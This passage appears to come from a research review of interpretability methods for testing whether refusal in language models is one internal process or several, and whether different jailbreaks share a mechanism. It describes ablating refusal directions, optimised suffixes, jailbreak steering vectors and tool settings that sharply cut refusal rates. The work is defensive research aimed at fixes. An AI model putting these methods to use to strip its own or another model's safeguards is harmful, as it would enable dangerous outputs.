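The control can also hide a process that the routes really do share. Suppose A and B both succeed by weakening the same refusal signal. The generic push strengthens that signal, so correcting for the push would remove what the two routes share. To check for this, the researcher can measure the signal when a request is asked plainly and refused, and again when the same request arrives by route A or B. If both routes lower the signal, and returning it to its ordinary level restores refusal, the signal is part of how both routes work. If refusal returns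 only when she pushes the signal well beyond that level, she has probably found a general way to cause refusals rather than a process the routes share.

### Double dissociation

In the first matrix, it is safer to compare entries within a column than along a row. A column concerns a single route, so differences in how easily routes fail can't affect the comparison. A and B show a *double dissociation* if

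T(A,A) > T(B,A) and T(B,B) > T(A,B)

so that each route suffers more from its own intervention than from the other's. If only the first inequality held, the intervention from A might simply be stronger. That can't explain both. The invented matrix passes with 0.90 against 0.75 in each column, so the same numbers that suggested a shared process also contained evidence of a difference.

Researchers often run this test on components instead of directions. They select the neurons or attention heads that contribute most to each route and remove each set in turn. Removing enough components of any kind will damage a model, so they compare the results with those of removing random components. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether refusals in conversation and refusals of tool use can be disrupted separately. It drew its random neurons from the same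 layers as the selected ones and matched them on the size of their overall contribution. However, it used only one random set for each comparison, so it can't show how much the effect varies between random sets.

The result can depend on the choice of control. In one experiment from *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), removing a group of attention heads from the model Pythia-2.8B destroyed 97.1% of the model's gain from having seen a sequence before. Removing a random set of the same size, drawn from the remaining heads, destroyed 2.9%. Removing a random set matched by layer destroyed 90.5%, but the original group was so large (443 of the model's 1,024 heads) that this control had to include 222 of the same heads. In another model, GPT-Neo, even the size-matched control destroyed 63.5%, so reporting only the group's effect would have made much general damage look specific to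 those heads.

Even a well-controlled double dissociation doesn't rule out that the two processes meet later in the model. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) examines two kinds of refusal in Gemma-2-9B-IT, one that warns about dangerous content and one that deflects the question. At layer 20, each depended more on its own internal features than on the other's. This could reflect two separate circuits, or two classifiers that feed one shared refusal mechanism. In the second case, removing features after the meeting point should affect both kinds alike, so the dissociation should fade in later layers. It persisted through layer 31, which the paper takes as evidence for two circuits. By that layer, however, removing one set of features had begun to affect the other kind of refusal too, though the confidence interval only just excluded zero. The model has 42 layers, so the two processes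 could still meet after layer 31.

A component's activity on both routes does not prove that they share a process. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compares refusals due to missing knowledge with refusals of unsafe requests. It classifies attention heads as common or specific by how strongly they contribute to each refusal direction. Removing the heads specific to knowledge refusals usually weakened the knowledge-refusal direction more than removing random heads did. Removing the common heads had smaller and less consistent effects, and sometimes strengthened the signal slightly.

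### Swapping states between runs

Activation patching allows a sharper test. Suppose a researcher has used only route A to find a state S that seems to control whether the model complies. She copies the value of S from a run in which the model refused into a route B run in which it complied. The model should now refuse if B also depends on S, but still comply if B works through some other state. She can also copy S from a successful route B run into a run on a plain request that the model would normally refuse. If S is enough to carry the effect of route B, the model should comply.

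Unlike a strong push along a direction, these swaps use values that the model produces on real inputs, so they can help distinguish a route from a lever.

The theory of *causal abstraction* makes the reasoning exact. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use it to define what it is for a network to carry out an algorithm. The researcher writes down a small algorithm, such as "comply if S is on, otherwise refuse", and a mapping that specifies which activations count as S being on. She then checks that

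τ(Run(L with change i)) = Run(H with change ω(i))

Here L is the network, H is the algorithm, and i is a change to the network. The mapping ω translates that change into a change to the algorithm, and τ translates the network's resulting state into a state of the algorithm. The equation holds when running the changed network and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating the change and then running the algorithm with it. In practice, researchers try many swaps and report the *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of swaps on which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

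To find a shared stage S, researchers also need to know where the network represents it. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement between an algorithm and a network under interventions doesn't by itself show where the network represents each variable. A stricter form of causal abstraction, called *constructive* abstraction, assigns each variable in the algorithm to a separate block of the network.

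Those blocks are rarely neat groups of neurons. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that had learned to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, meaning that both pairs match or both differ. The obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two answers. Researchers could find no sets of neurons that represented those intermediate answers, but they found the answers represented after rotating the space of activations. A method called distributed alignment search uses training to find a suitable rotation.

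An *attribution graph* shows which internal features contributed to the output for a single prompt and how strongly each one affected the next. Comparing graphs for routes A and B might reveal a whole chain of shared stages instead of one. But researchers build these graphs by replacing parts of the model with a more readable approximation, which may add steps that the model doesn't take or miss some that it does. A feature that appears in both graphs is therefore a good candidate for a swap between runs, which provides stronger evidence.

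### Several explanations can fit equally well

These tests all seem to assume that a model has one correct explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested that assumption on networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, a function that outputs 1 when its two inputs differ and 0 when they match. They listed every *circuit*, or part of the network that connects inputs to output, and found 85 that each computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, there were more than 500 different interpretations of what the neurons in each of these circuits were doing.

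They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network that matched each one under swaps. They found 159 mappings with perfect accuracy, including some for both algorithms. As the number of neurons per layer rose from two to five, the median number of circuit-based explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four tasks.

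Language models are far larger and learn many more tasks, so these results don't show how many explanations fit a chatbot's refusals. Méloux and colleagues accept this, but say that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in larger models should show why. They also suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique if it is good enough to predict and control a model's behaviour.

That suggestion is attractive for fixes, because two accounts that agree about the effect of every fix are equally useful to a developer. But a circuit can reproduce a behaviour perfectly and still give wrong predictions about fixes. In the earlier model, either P or Q is enough for a harmful answer, and route A switches on both while route B switches on only Q. A circuit containing only P reproduces route A, and so does a circuit containing only Q. A researcher who found the first circuit would conclude that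 A and B share nothing, while one who found the second would conclude that they share Q. Each would wrongly expect that turning off the state she had found would stop route A.

Swaps have a similar weakness if the mapping is too flexible. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that under fairly mild conditions, and with no limit on the mapping's complexity, any network can be matched to any algorithm. They then trained flexible mappings on language models that had random weights and so had learned nothing. The task was to complete sentences such as "Kristi gave it to" with the recipient's name, after an introduction that mentioned Kristi and Juana. The mappings reached 100% accuracy under swaps by supplying the structure that the models lacked.

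Allowing only linear mappings avoids that result, and the match then came close to perfect only in a fully trained model. But there is evidence that networks store some information non-linearly, so a linear test could miss a real shared stage. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow, and they compare the problem to an older, unresolved debate about how powerful a probe should be.

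Geiger and colleagues reply that a network may count as implementing an algorithm even under a contrived mapping, but that not every such mapping gives a good explanation. A good explanation predicts what the system will do on new inputs, and a mapping that doesn't reflect how the system works is unlikely to do that. This suggests that researchers comparing routes should fit the mapping on some routes and then, without adjusting it, use it to predict the results of swaps on a route they left out.

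Allowing only linear mappings isn't a complete safeguard either. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) looked in the model Pythia-1b for a rule that no competent speaker follows, under which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. Pythia-1b doesn't follow this rule, yet they found a linear mapping under which swapping a "gender" state between sentences changed whether the verb was singular or plural.

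Copying part of an activation from one run into another can link two directions that the model doesn't connect. In a simplified case, suppose the first coordinate of an activation represents gender (−1 for "man", +1 for "woman") and the second controls the verb (negative for singular, positive for plural). Both subjects are singular, so "man" is at (−1, −1) and "woman" at (1, −1). Treating the diagonal direction (1, 1) as a single variable and copying its value from the "woman" run into the "man" run moves the activation from (−1, −1) to (0, 0). The verb coordinate rises from −1 to 0, although neither sentence contained anything plural. A mapping that also stretches the space can push it above zero, into the plural range.

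The same could happen with jailbreaks. A mapping trained to find one state behind routes A and B might combine a direction that only distinguishes jailbreak prompts from plain ones with another that controls refusal. It would pass the swap test on both routes, but this would show only that the combination can change refusal, not that the routes share a process.

Ablation gives some protection. *Parasite Features* also describes a state in Llama-3.1-8B that appeared to record whether to carry a one in two-digit addition. Swapping it could change the model's answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 81. With the two-dimensional subspace containing that state removed, the model still got 98.8% of sums right, compared with 99.1% normally and about the same after removing random subspaces. Swapping the state was enough to change the answer, but the model apparently didn't need the state to add. The paper doesn't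 treat this as proof, because models can compensate for a missing component.

Researchers had already debated a narrower version of the problem. In 2024, Makelov and colleagues claimed that a swap is misleading if it relies on a direction that has no effect on the output. Wu and colleagues replied that relying on such a direction doesn't by itself make a finding spurious, because a real representation may also extend into directions that later layers ignore. In the later work, the question is instead whether the model itself connects the two directions, which is harder to establish but closer to what a developer needs to know.

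### What replaces the missing part

Ablation results also depend on what replaces the removed component. Suppose a component outputs roughly 5 on every prompt and later layers have adjusted to that constant. The component carries no information about any route, but setting its output to zero could still disrupt both A and B and make them look as if they shared a stage. Setting the output to its average of 5 would change almost nothing.

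The average can mislead as well. If a component outputs 0 on some prompts and 10 on others, an average of 5 may be a value that later layers have never received. Copying in the value from another prompt avoids this, but the result depends on which prompt the researcher chose. A shared stage that appears under both averaging and copying is more credible than one that appears only when a component is set to zero. If the methods disagree, the disagreement belongs in the report, because the conclusion may depend on which method was used.

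### Fixing the prediction before trying the fix

With so many tests, controls and kinds of ablation, researchers who already know that a fix transferred could probably find an internal state that seems to explain it. They can guard against this by committing themselves in advance:

1. Choose the routes, the harmful requests, the number of tries and the judge. Set aside some requests for the final test, and keep at least one route out of the search for shared states.
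2. Look for a state that lies on several routes, using swaps on the remaining requests. Compare its effect with random components and with a generic push towards refusal, and repeat the result with a second kind of ablation.
3. Fit any mapping on the chosen routes, then use it unchanged to predict swaps on the route left out.
4. Write down the expected transfer of the fix to every route, including those where it should fail, and the largest acceptable rise in refusals of harmless requests. Deposit this in a dated record that the team can't edit.
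5. Build the fix using route A alone, and check on route A that it changed the state as intended.
6. Test every route on the requests set aside, and compare the results with the record.

The prediction should be compared with one from a simpler explanation. Suppose that if the routes share a stage, the fix should cut route B's success from 40% to 10%, but if the fix just makes the model more likely to refuse in general, success should fall only to 30%. The team can estimate the second figure by applying a generic push towards refusal that produces the same number of false refusals as the fix. If both explanations implied 10%, the test couldn't favour either.

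The test also needs enough requests to tell the predictions apart. If 20 out of 200 requests succeed on route B after the fix, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 15%, which rules out the rival account's prediction of 30%. With 2 out of 20, the observed rate is the same, but the interval runs from about 1% to 32%, so the result doesn't rule out either account.

Predictions that a fix will not transfer matter as much as predictions that it will. A team that expects every fix to transfer to every route will be right whenever a fix happens to be broad, even if its account of the model is wrong. Correctly predicting that a fix will transfer to route B but not to route C shows that the account can distinguish between routes. If the prediction is wrong, the researchers can revise the account, but they then need to test it on a route they did not use to revise it.

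## Is refusal one internal process or several?

Many fixes aim to strengthen refusal, so how well they block other routes to the same behaviour depends partly on whether a model has one refusal process or several. The answer has become more complicated since 2024.

### The single refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues switched refusal off and on in 13 models from five families, the largest with 72 billion parameters. They first removed each model's chosen direction at every layer and token position while the model answered 100 harmful instructions. Models that had refused nearly all of these now refused far fewer. When the researchers instead added the direction at a single layer, the models began to refuse instructions from a set of 100 harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to give the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

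The paper describes the direction as both necessary and sufficient for refusal. Removing it mostly left scores on tests of general knowledge, science and arithmetic close to the originals. Because such a narrow edit had a large effect in many different models, it was natural to read refusal as a single process.

Arditi and colleagues called their result an existence proof, and noted that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal. One of their results also suggests that something other than the direction can hold a model back. After they edited the weights of Llama-2 7B to remove the direction, the model gave harmful answers to 79.9% of 159 harmful requests without its default system prompt, which contains safety guidelines, but to only 22.6% with it. The measure counts harmful answers and not refusals, however, so some of the difference may come from evasive replies.

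The experiment also couldn't have detected two processes that both write along the same line. Removing the line everywhere would disable both.

The result doesn't hold for every model. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) describes a test on GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. Removing the direction computed at the end of the prompt turned only 4% of refusals on new requests into coherent compliance. Removing a direction averaged over the model's written reasoning ended 88% of refusals, but only because the model stopped producing coherent text. A better search might still find a direction that works.

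On the other side, *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports that a rotation of activation space can map a refusal direction from a transformer to a state-space model, an architecture that replaces attention with a running summary of the text. Removing the mapped direction made the state-space model comply with harmful requests, though the effect was weaker in some of the architectures tested. This suggests that very different models learn a similar representation of refusal, but it doesn't show that any of them has only one.

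### Cones and independent directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by gradient descent instead of by averaging activations. Their search favoured directions that make a model refuse harmless requests when added, and that make it answer harmful requests when removed without changing its answers to harmless ones.

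They found whole regions of such directions, which they call *concept cones*. A cone contains every combination

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with no λ below zero (and not all zero)

where the b's are directions at right angles to each other. In two dimensions, the cone between (1, 0) and (0, 1) is a quarter of the plane. Wollschläger and colleagues found refusal cones with up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. The worst directions in a cone became less effective as the number of dimensions grew, and more quickly in smaller models.

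A single mechanism can produce a cone of refusal directions. Suppose a later component adds the two coordinates of an activation, and the model refuses when the total exceeds 3. Pushing the activation along any direction in the quarter-plane where both coordinates are positive raises the total, so all these directions control refusal through that one component.

Wollschläger and colleagues therefore wanted a stricter test than right angles. They call two directions *representationally independent* if removing either one leaves the other as strongly expressed as before, at every layer:

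cos(x, r₁) = cos(x after removing r₂, r₁), and the same with r₁ and r₂ exchanged

Here x is the model's activation at a given layer. Directions at right angles often fail this test, because later layers can mix them. In one case, removing a direction weakened the difference-in-means direction in later layers, even though the two were at right angles.

The search nevertheless found several directions that were nearly independent of the difference-in-means direction and of one another. Removing any one of them produced more harmful answers than removing a random direction, although the directions found later had smaller effects. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of them together steadily raised attack success, which exceeded the single-direction baseline with four or more directions and then levelled off. Removing several difference-in-means directions taken from different layers gave no such gain.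 The paper concludes that several distinct mechanisms drive refusal.

Prompts alone can also suppress at least one of these directions. The researchers optimised suffixes to suppress the first independent direction when appended to a harmful request, and these got harmful answers 36% of the time, about as often as removing the direction directly. This makes it less likely that the search had only found a quirk of the activation space that no prompt ever affects.

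But the imaginary component that adds two coordinates would pass the same tests. Removing the first coordinate leaves the second unchanged, so the two are independent. The model refuses a harmful request at (4, 1), where the total is 5, but complies when removing the first coordinate reduces the total to 1. A request at (4, 4) has a total of 8, which falls to 4 without the first coordinate, so the model still refuses until the second is removed too. Attack success therefore rises with each direction removed, even though both signals feed one output stage. Representational independence shows that two signals don't feed each other, but it doesn't rule out a later stage that combines them.

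The additive result is evidence against full redundancy, in which any one process would be enough to refuse any harmful request, because removing one direction would then have changed nothing. A developer might want to train such redundancy into a model. Wollschläger and colleagues add that they optimised every direction towards the same target answers, which may have kept the search from finding mechanisms that differ more.

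### Refusals of different kinds

Another way to look for several processes is to sort refusals by what the model is refusing. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a direction for each of eleven categories of refusal in two models. According to the summary in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, steering along any of these directions produced refusals about equally well, and the choice of direction mainly affected how the model phrased its refusal.

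The second of these papers looks at two categories in Gemma-2-9B-IT, harmful requests and questions about the model itself, such as a request for its system prompt. It fitted a direction to each category, and the two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.25. The direction given by Arditi and colleagues' method had a cosine similarity of 0.68 with the direction for harmful requests, but only 0.24 with the direction for questions about the model.

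The model initially refused all the harmful requests and all the questions about itself. When the researchers removed the 250 internal features most closely tied to harmful requests, it refused 55% of those requests and still refused all the questions about itself. When they instead removed the 250 features tied to questions about itself, it refused 35% of those questions and 95% of the harmful requests. This double dissociation could reflect either two refusal circuits or two classifiers feeding one refusal stage.

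The paper favours two circuits partly because the effects appear at different depths. Removing features at layer 9 affected only the questions about the model, while the effect on harmful requests was clear by layer 20. Two classifiers, one of which finishes at an earlier layer, could explain this difference equally well.

The double dissociation is also weaker than it appears from the refusal rates. The 35% comes from a classifier that looks for typical refusal phrases. When a language model rated compliance from 0 to 5, the score for questions about the tested model rose by only 0.20, with a confidence interval that includes zero. Most of the lost refusals had become deflections, so the tested model worded its answers differently but disclosed little more. The spillover at layer 31 was also large. Removing the features for harmful requests raised compliance on questions about the model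 by 0.65, compared with 0.20 for removing those questions' own features. Each category had only 10 to 20 test prompts, which is too few to establish either account.

The clearest result is a change in the wording of refusals. Adding the direction for harmful requests while Gemma answered questions about itself raised its use of words such as "dangerous" and "illegal" from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens, whereas random directions of the same size gave about 1 to 2. The model mostly kept refusing, but in the language it normally uses for harmful requests. So two directions can differ inside a model and change how it refuses without corresponding to two separate decisions to refuse.

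### Refusal in conversation and with tools

A model acting as an agent can call tools, for example to send an email or delete a file. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, researchers at KU Leuven compared refusals in this setting with refusals in conversation. They gave eight open models harmful tasks from AgentHarm, a benchmark for agents, and presented each task under five conditions.

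In plain chat, the model had no tools and had to answer in prose. A second condition added a system prompt for an autonomous assistant, but no tools. In two more, the model could see the relevant tools but was told to answer in prose. One of these used the same system prompt, and the other used a milder version that didn't urge the model to use tools. In the last, the model had the tools and was told to use them. The table shows the share of harmful tasks each model refused.

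| Model | Chat | Agent prompt, no tools | Tools visible, milder prompt | Tools visible | Told to use tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1% | 99.0% | 78.7% | 74.4% | 53.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 96.3% | 55.1% | 39.5% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 96.9% | 81.1% | 73.0% | 29.5% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 72.5% | 80.6% | 64.2% | 53.5% | 45.4% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 94.0% | 87.1% | 85.0% | 78.0% |
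| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 92.1% | 85.7% | 79.1% | 67.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 98.1% | 88.9% | 82.6% | 79.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2% | 97.4% | 71.5% | 64.2% | 60.7% |

Refusal fell in every model between plain chat and tool use, by 15.5 points in Gemma-4-12B and by 84.4 in Llama-3.1-8B. The agent prompt alone made no consistent difference. Making the tools visible accounted for 35% to 88% of the final drop, or 23% to 62% with the milder prompt, even though the model still had instructions to reply in prose.

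The models still distinguished harmful from benign tasks internally when tools were involved. A direction that separated the two kinds of task in chat also separated them in the tool setting, with an AUC between 0.76 and 0.91, and the tool direction separated them in chat with an AUC between 0.73 and 0.94. The models represented harm somewhat differently in the two settings, since the cosine similarity between the chat and tool directions was between 0.22 and 0.71, while that between two estimates from the same setting was at least 0.94.

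To test whether different neurons produced the harm signal in each setting, the researchers identified neurons in four late layers that contributed more to the signal in one setting than in the other. They then set these neurons to their average value on benign tasks. In all seven dense models (those that use all their parameters for every token), each setting's harm signal weakened more when its own neurons were changed than when the other setting's were, provided the sets were large enough. With 8,000 neurons changed, both settings showed this pattern on 50% to 89% of tasks, depending on the model.

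Attention heads were less clearly divided between settings than neurons were. In 8 of 28 comparisons, removing the other setting's heads did more damage than removing the setting's own. The eighth model, gpt-oss-20b, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, showed no consistent division between neurons either.

These ablations measured the harm signal, not refusal. Most of the models refused so consistently in chat that the researchers had too few examples of compliance to compute a chat refusal direction. The result is good evidence that partly different signals contribute to refusal in the two settings, but it is less informative about whether those signals converge.

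Models were also more likely to refuse in chat than in the other setting when the reading on the harm direction was the same. The gap was largest among the tasks with the lowest harm readings, where refusal rates differed by 43 to 98 percentage points.

### Why safety in chat may not carry over to agents

Suppose a model rates the harm of each request from 0 to 10. In chat it refuses anything rated above 2, but when it has tools it refuses only above 6. It would therefore refuse a request rated 4 in chat but carry it out with tools. More refusal training in chat might lower the chat threshold from 2 to 1, which would improve the model's refusal score in chat without changing what it does with tools. Training that made the model rate harm higher in both settings would also increase refusals with tools, but only for requests whose rating rose above 6.

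Seven of the eight models refused between 89% and 100% of harmful tasks in chat, but only between 10% and 79% when told to use tools, so a developer who tested only in chat would see little sign of the problem. Refusals with tools were also easier to break. For each model, the researchers took 8 to 12 tasks that it refused in both settings and optimised a meaningless suffix against each task for at most 40 steps. On Qwen3-32B, this broke 92% of refusals with tools and 8% in chat. On Ministral-3-8B, it broke 100% and 92%, while the two Gemma models mostly held out in both settings.

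Some of the gap may come from the chat baseline. AgentHarm's tasks require actions that a chat model can't carry out, and in plain chat the models also refused between 23% and 61% of benign tasks, even excluding replies that cited only missing tools. The chat figures may therefore partly reflect a tendency to refuse any task of this kind, harmful or not. The two settings also used different measures of compliance, an actual tool call in the agent setting and a language model's judgement in chat. The study can't show which stage of training produced the difference, so it is hard to know where a developer should intervene.

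### Refusal across languages

Translating a request changes its wording but keeps its meaning, so it is a good test of whether refusals share a process. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) ran this test with harmful and harmless prompts in 14 languages. Removing a direction computed from English prompts nearly eliminated refusal in the other languages, and directions from German, Chinese and Thai worked about as well.

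Only one of the 14 languages, Yoruba, was clearly short of training data. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, using Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Before any intervention, this model complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. Where compliance starts at 92%, an intervention can add at most 8 points, so Ivanova measured the share of the remaining room that it used:

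Δ = (compliance after − compliance before) / (1 − compliance before)

The English direction raised compliance to nearly 100% in every language. The Belarusian direction also worked well, except on Bashkir, where Δ was only 0.13. Directions computed from Bashkir and Tajik did little to refusals in English, and in their own languages Δ was −1.30 and 0.00. The negative value means that removing the Bashkir direction made the model comply less often in Bashkir. (With so little room, a small number of changed answers moves Δ a long way.)

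Ivanova concludes that universality is a matter of degree. But the failures are weak evidence for a separate refusal process in Bashkir or Tajik. A difference-in-means direction can capture refusal only if the model tends to refuse one of the two sets of prompts. In Tajik, the model rarely refuses either set, so the direction may mostly reflect a difference in topic.

Adding the English direction is more informative. It cut compliance from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. Ivanova stresses that this effect is weaker than in Belarusian, where compliance dropped to 1%. Even so, the model could evidently refuse in Tajik when something triggered refusal, but ordinary harmful requests mostly did not trigger it.

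Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) reach a similar view in *Minionese*, which covers 18 languages and three other models. In languages with a moderate amount of training data, probes could still separate harmful requests from harmless ones (AUC of at least 0.85), but the signal along the refusal direction was often too weak to cause a refusal. In the languages with the least training data, such as Yoruba and Zulu, the probes performed close to chance in late layers. A developer would have to strengthen the link from harm to refusal in the first group, and teach the model to recognise harm in the second.

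Ifebi and colleagues also fitted a five-dimensional refusal cone to each model. Only the first direction separated harmful from harmless prompts well across languages, and the others gave separations that were near zero or reversed. They fitted the cones to recorded activations without intervening on the directions, so the extra directions may not control refusal in any language. If they do control it, a fix that relied on them could work in English and make the model less safe in other languages.

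### Weighing the readings

Much of this evidence is consistent with a single refusal mechanism that can be influenced in many ways. Directions from different languages and different categories of refusal can produce similar effects when researchers intervene on them. But these interventions may share only a way of controlling refusal, so the results are better evidence of how refusal can be controlled than of how the model produces it. GPT-OSS-20B is a harder case, since removing the directions tried there did not produce coherent compliance.

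The view that refusal involves entirely separate mechanisms is harder to support. The best evidence for it comes from the neuron experiments with tools and from the two categories in Gemma. But the neuron experiments measured a stage before refusal, and the two categories showed signs of shared processing in later layers.

In the dense models, refusal seems best described as one output stage with several inputs. This allows a model to detect harm through different neurons in chat and when using tools. It also explains why refusal can fail in Tajik but return when a researcher adds the English refusal direction. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* describes a similar structure, in which different types of refusal share a commitment to refuse, which the model then adapts to each type. Directions learned from safety refusals also worked on refusals for lack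 of knowledge, more readily than the reverse.

The output stage may not be a single place, though. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026), researchers added a multilingual model's harm direction at layer 10 in a single pass. The refusal word became more likely for about two layers, and then the effect vanished. The same direction produced refusals when they kept applying it as the model wrote its answer. A test that changes one layer at one token could therefore miss a shared stage that builds up over many tokens.

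If chat and tool use share an output stage, making it more sensitive should help in both, but the model would also refuse more harmless requests. To help settle whether they share one, researchers could take a task that the model refuses in chat but carries out with tools, and copy the late-layer state from the chat run into the tool run as the model begins its answer. If the amount of refusal signal that chat normally produces is enough to stop the tool call, the two settings probably share an output stage. If the call goes ahead, either the output stages are separate or the swap missed the tokens where the decision builds up. Repeating the swap over more tokens would help distinguish these explanations.

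## Do different jailbreaks work through the same internal process?

People usually group jailbreaks into families by how the prompt is made. In *Jailbroken* (2023), Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt tried instead to group them by why they succeed, and proposed two causes.

A chat model learns both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak can exploit *competing objectives* by making these aims conflict, for instance by telling the model not to use the phrases it normally uses to refuse. It can also exploit *mismatched generalisation* by putting a request in a form, such as an encoding, that the model learned to understand in pretraining but that safety training didn't cover.

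If these are the real causes, a fix for one jailbreak should transfer mainly to others with the same cause. But Wei and colleagues treated the models as black boxes and studied only their behaviour, as He, Xu and colleagues note in *JailbreakLens* (2024). Two jailbreaks could both exploit competing objectives and still change different internal states.

### Steering against many jailbreaks with one vector

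*Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2024) provides the best-known evidence for a shared process. The researchers tried 25 types of jailbreak on 352 harmful requests in four open chat models from 2023 and 2024, with 7 to 14 billion parameters. For each type that worked well, they computed a *jailbreak vector*, the average change in activations when the jailbreak is added to a request, measured in a middle layer at the last token of the instruction. The vectors for different types pointed in broadly similar directions, with cosine similarities mostly between 0.4 and 0.6.

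To test whether the similarity mattered, Ball and colleagues collected 20 successful jailbreaks of each type, so the success rate started at 100%. They subtracted one type's vector at every token while the model answered. This reduced the average success rate across all types to between 0 and 14%, depending on the vector and the model. Subtracting a random vector of the same length reduced it only to between 57% and 71%.

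Each average covers 12 to 14 jailbreak types, so a vector's effect on its own type contributes little to it. One vector came from suffixes that an optimiser generated separately for each request and that look like nonsense to a human reader. It stopped every jailbreak in the test, in all three models where the researchers tried it. The vectors also worked between jailbreaks that exploit competing objectives and those that exploit mismatched generalisation.

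Ball and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, adding a jailbreak vector while the model read a plain harmful request. The model gave harmful answers between 27% and 93% of the time, compared with 0 to 19% for a random vector. In the conference version of their paper, they conclude that diverse jailbreaks "may exploit a common internal mechanism".

### A shared process or a shared lever?

The cosine similarities between jailbreak vectors are weaker evidence of a shared process than they appear to be. Each vector is computed by subtracting activations on plain requests from activations on their jailbroken versions, and that shared baseline alone can produce cosines of this size. The model also usually refuses the plain version and answers the jailbroken one, so each vector partly reflects the difference between refusing and complying, however the jailbreak got the model to comply.

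Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, raise a similar doubt about earlier studies that found a model's internal states at the end of a jailbreak prompt resemble those at the end of a harmless one. The states may be alike only because the model is about to accept both prompts.

The steering results have the same problem. Using a random vector controls for general disruption, which did occur. In Qwen 14B, a random vector cut one jailbreak's success rate to 30%, mainly by making the model break off its answers. But a random vector doesn't push the model towards refusal, whereas subtracting the "complying minus refusing" vector does. That push could weaken different jailbreaks even if they don't work through the same process. A matched generic push towards refusal would be a stricter control.

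The amount subtracted also matters. Suppose the vectors for jailbreaks A and B both have length 1 and their cosine similarity is 0.5. Jailbreak B then moves the activation 0.5 units along A's vector. Subtracting A's vector moves it back 1 unit, leaving it 0.5 units past its value on the plain request. The model might refuse only because of this overshoot. A fairer test would move the activation back only to its plain-request value along A's vector. If the model then refused, this would be much better evidence that B works by changing the same state as A.

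The jailbreak that asks for harmful content in the form of a Wikipedia article fitted the pattern less well. Its vector was slightly less similar to the others, and subtracting it left average success at 13% in Vicuna 13B and 10% in Vicuna 7B, where most vectors left less than 4%. This might suggest that this jailbreak works differently.

But the Wikipedia vector's weakness in Vicuna 13B doesn't show that Wikipedia jailbreaks are hard to block. Three other vectors, including the one from optimised suffixes, cut success in that model to exactly zero across all jailbreak types, so they must have stopped all 20 Wikipedia jailbreaks. Perhaps the Wikipedia vector mostly captures the change of format and contains less of the difference between complying and refusing. In Qwen 14B, the Wikipedia vector left success at only 0.4%, so it isn't weak in every model.

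Ball and colleagues suggested that the common component might be a drop in the model's estimate of how harmful the request is. They computed a harmfulness direction from harmful and harmless questions, and found that most of the effective jailbreaks weakened the signal along it at the end of the instruction. But the drop was much smaller in MPT 7B than in the other models, and larger drops didn't correspond to higher success rates. A jailbreak that gives the model a villainous persona lowered the signal relatively little in Qwen 14B but succeeded on 97% of requests. The two types that lowered it most were not the most successful. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational and that jailbreaks may also succeed in other ways.

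### Probes that fail on new attacks

In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful prompts in five open models, and trained probes to predict from the last token of the prompt whether an attack would succeed. When tested on the attack methods they were trained on, the probes were right more than 80% of the time in three models and at least 70% in the other two.

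Kirch and colleagues then took the ten most successful attacks, trained probes on nine at a time, and tested them on the tenth. Average accuracy on the left-out attack was typically below 70%, and often worse than guessing. Nonlinear probes did little better than linear ones. Only the Mistral model, which the paper describes as lacking explicit safety fine-tuning, gave consistently better results. They conclude that different attacks exploit different features of the prompt.

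This test is harder than Ball's in one respect, because Kirch's probes had to separate successful uses of an attack from failed ones and couldn't pass just by detecting a jailbreak. But they may have learned a shortcut that fails on new attacks. Suppose attack A succeeds on 80% of requests and attack B on 20%, and the data contain equal numbers of each. A probe that only identifies the attack can predict success for A and failure for B, and be right 80% of the time. If a new attack resembles B but usually works, the probe will predict failure and do worse than chance.

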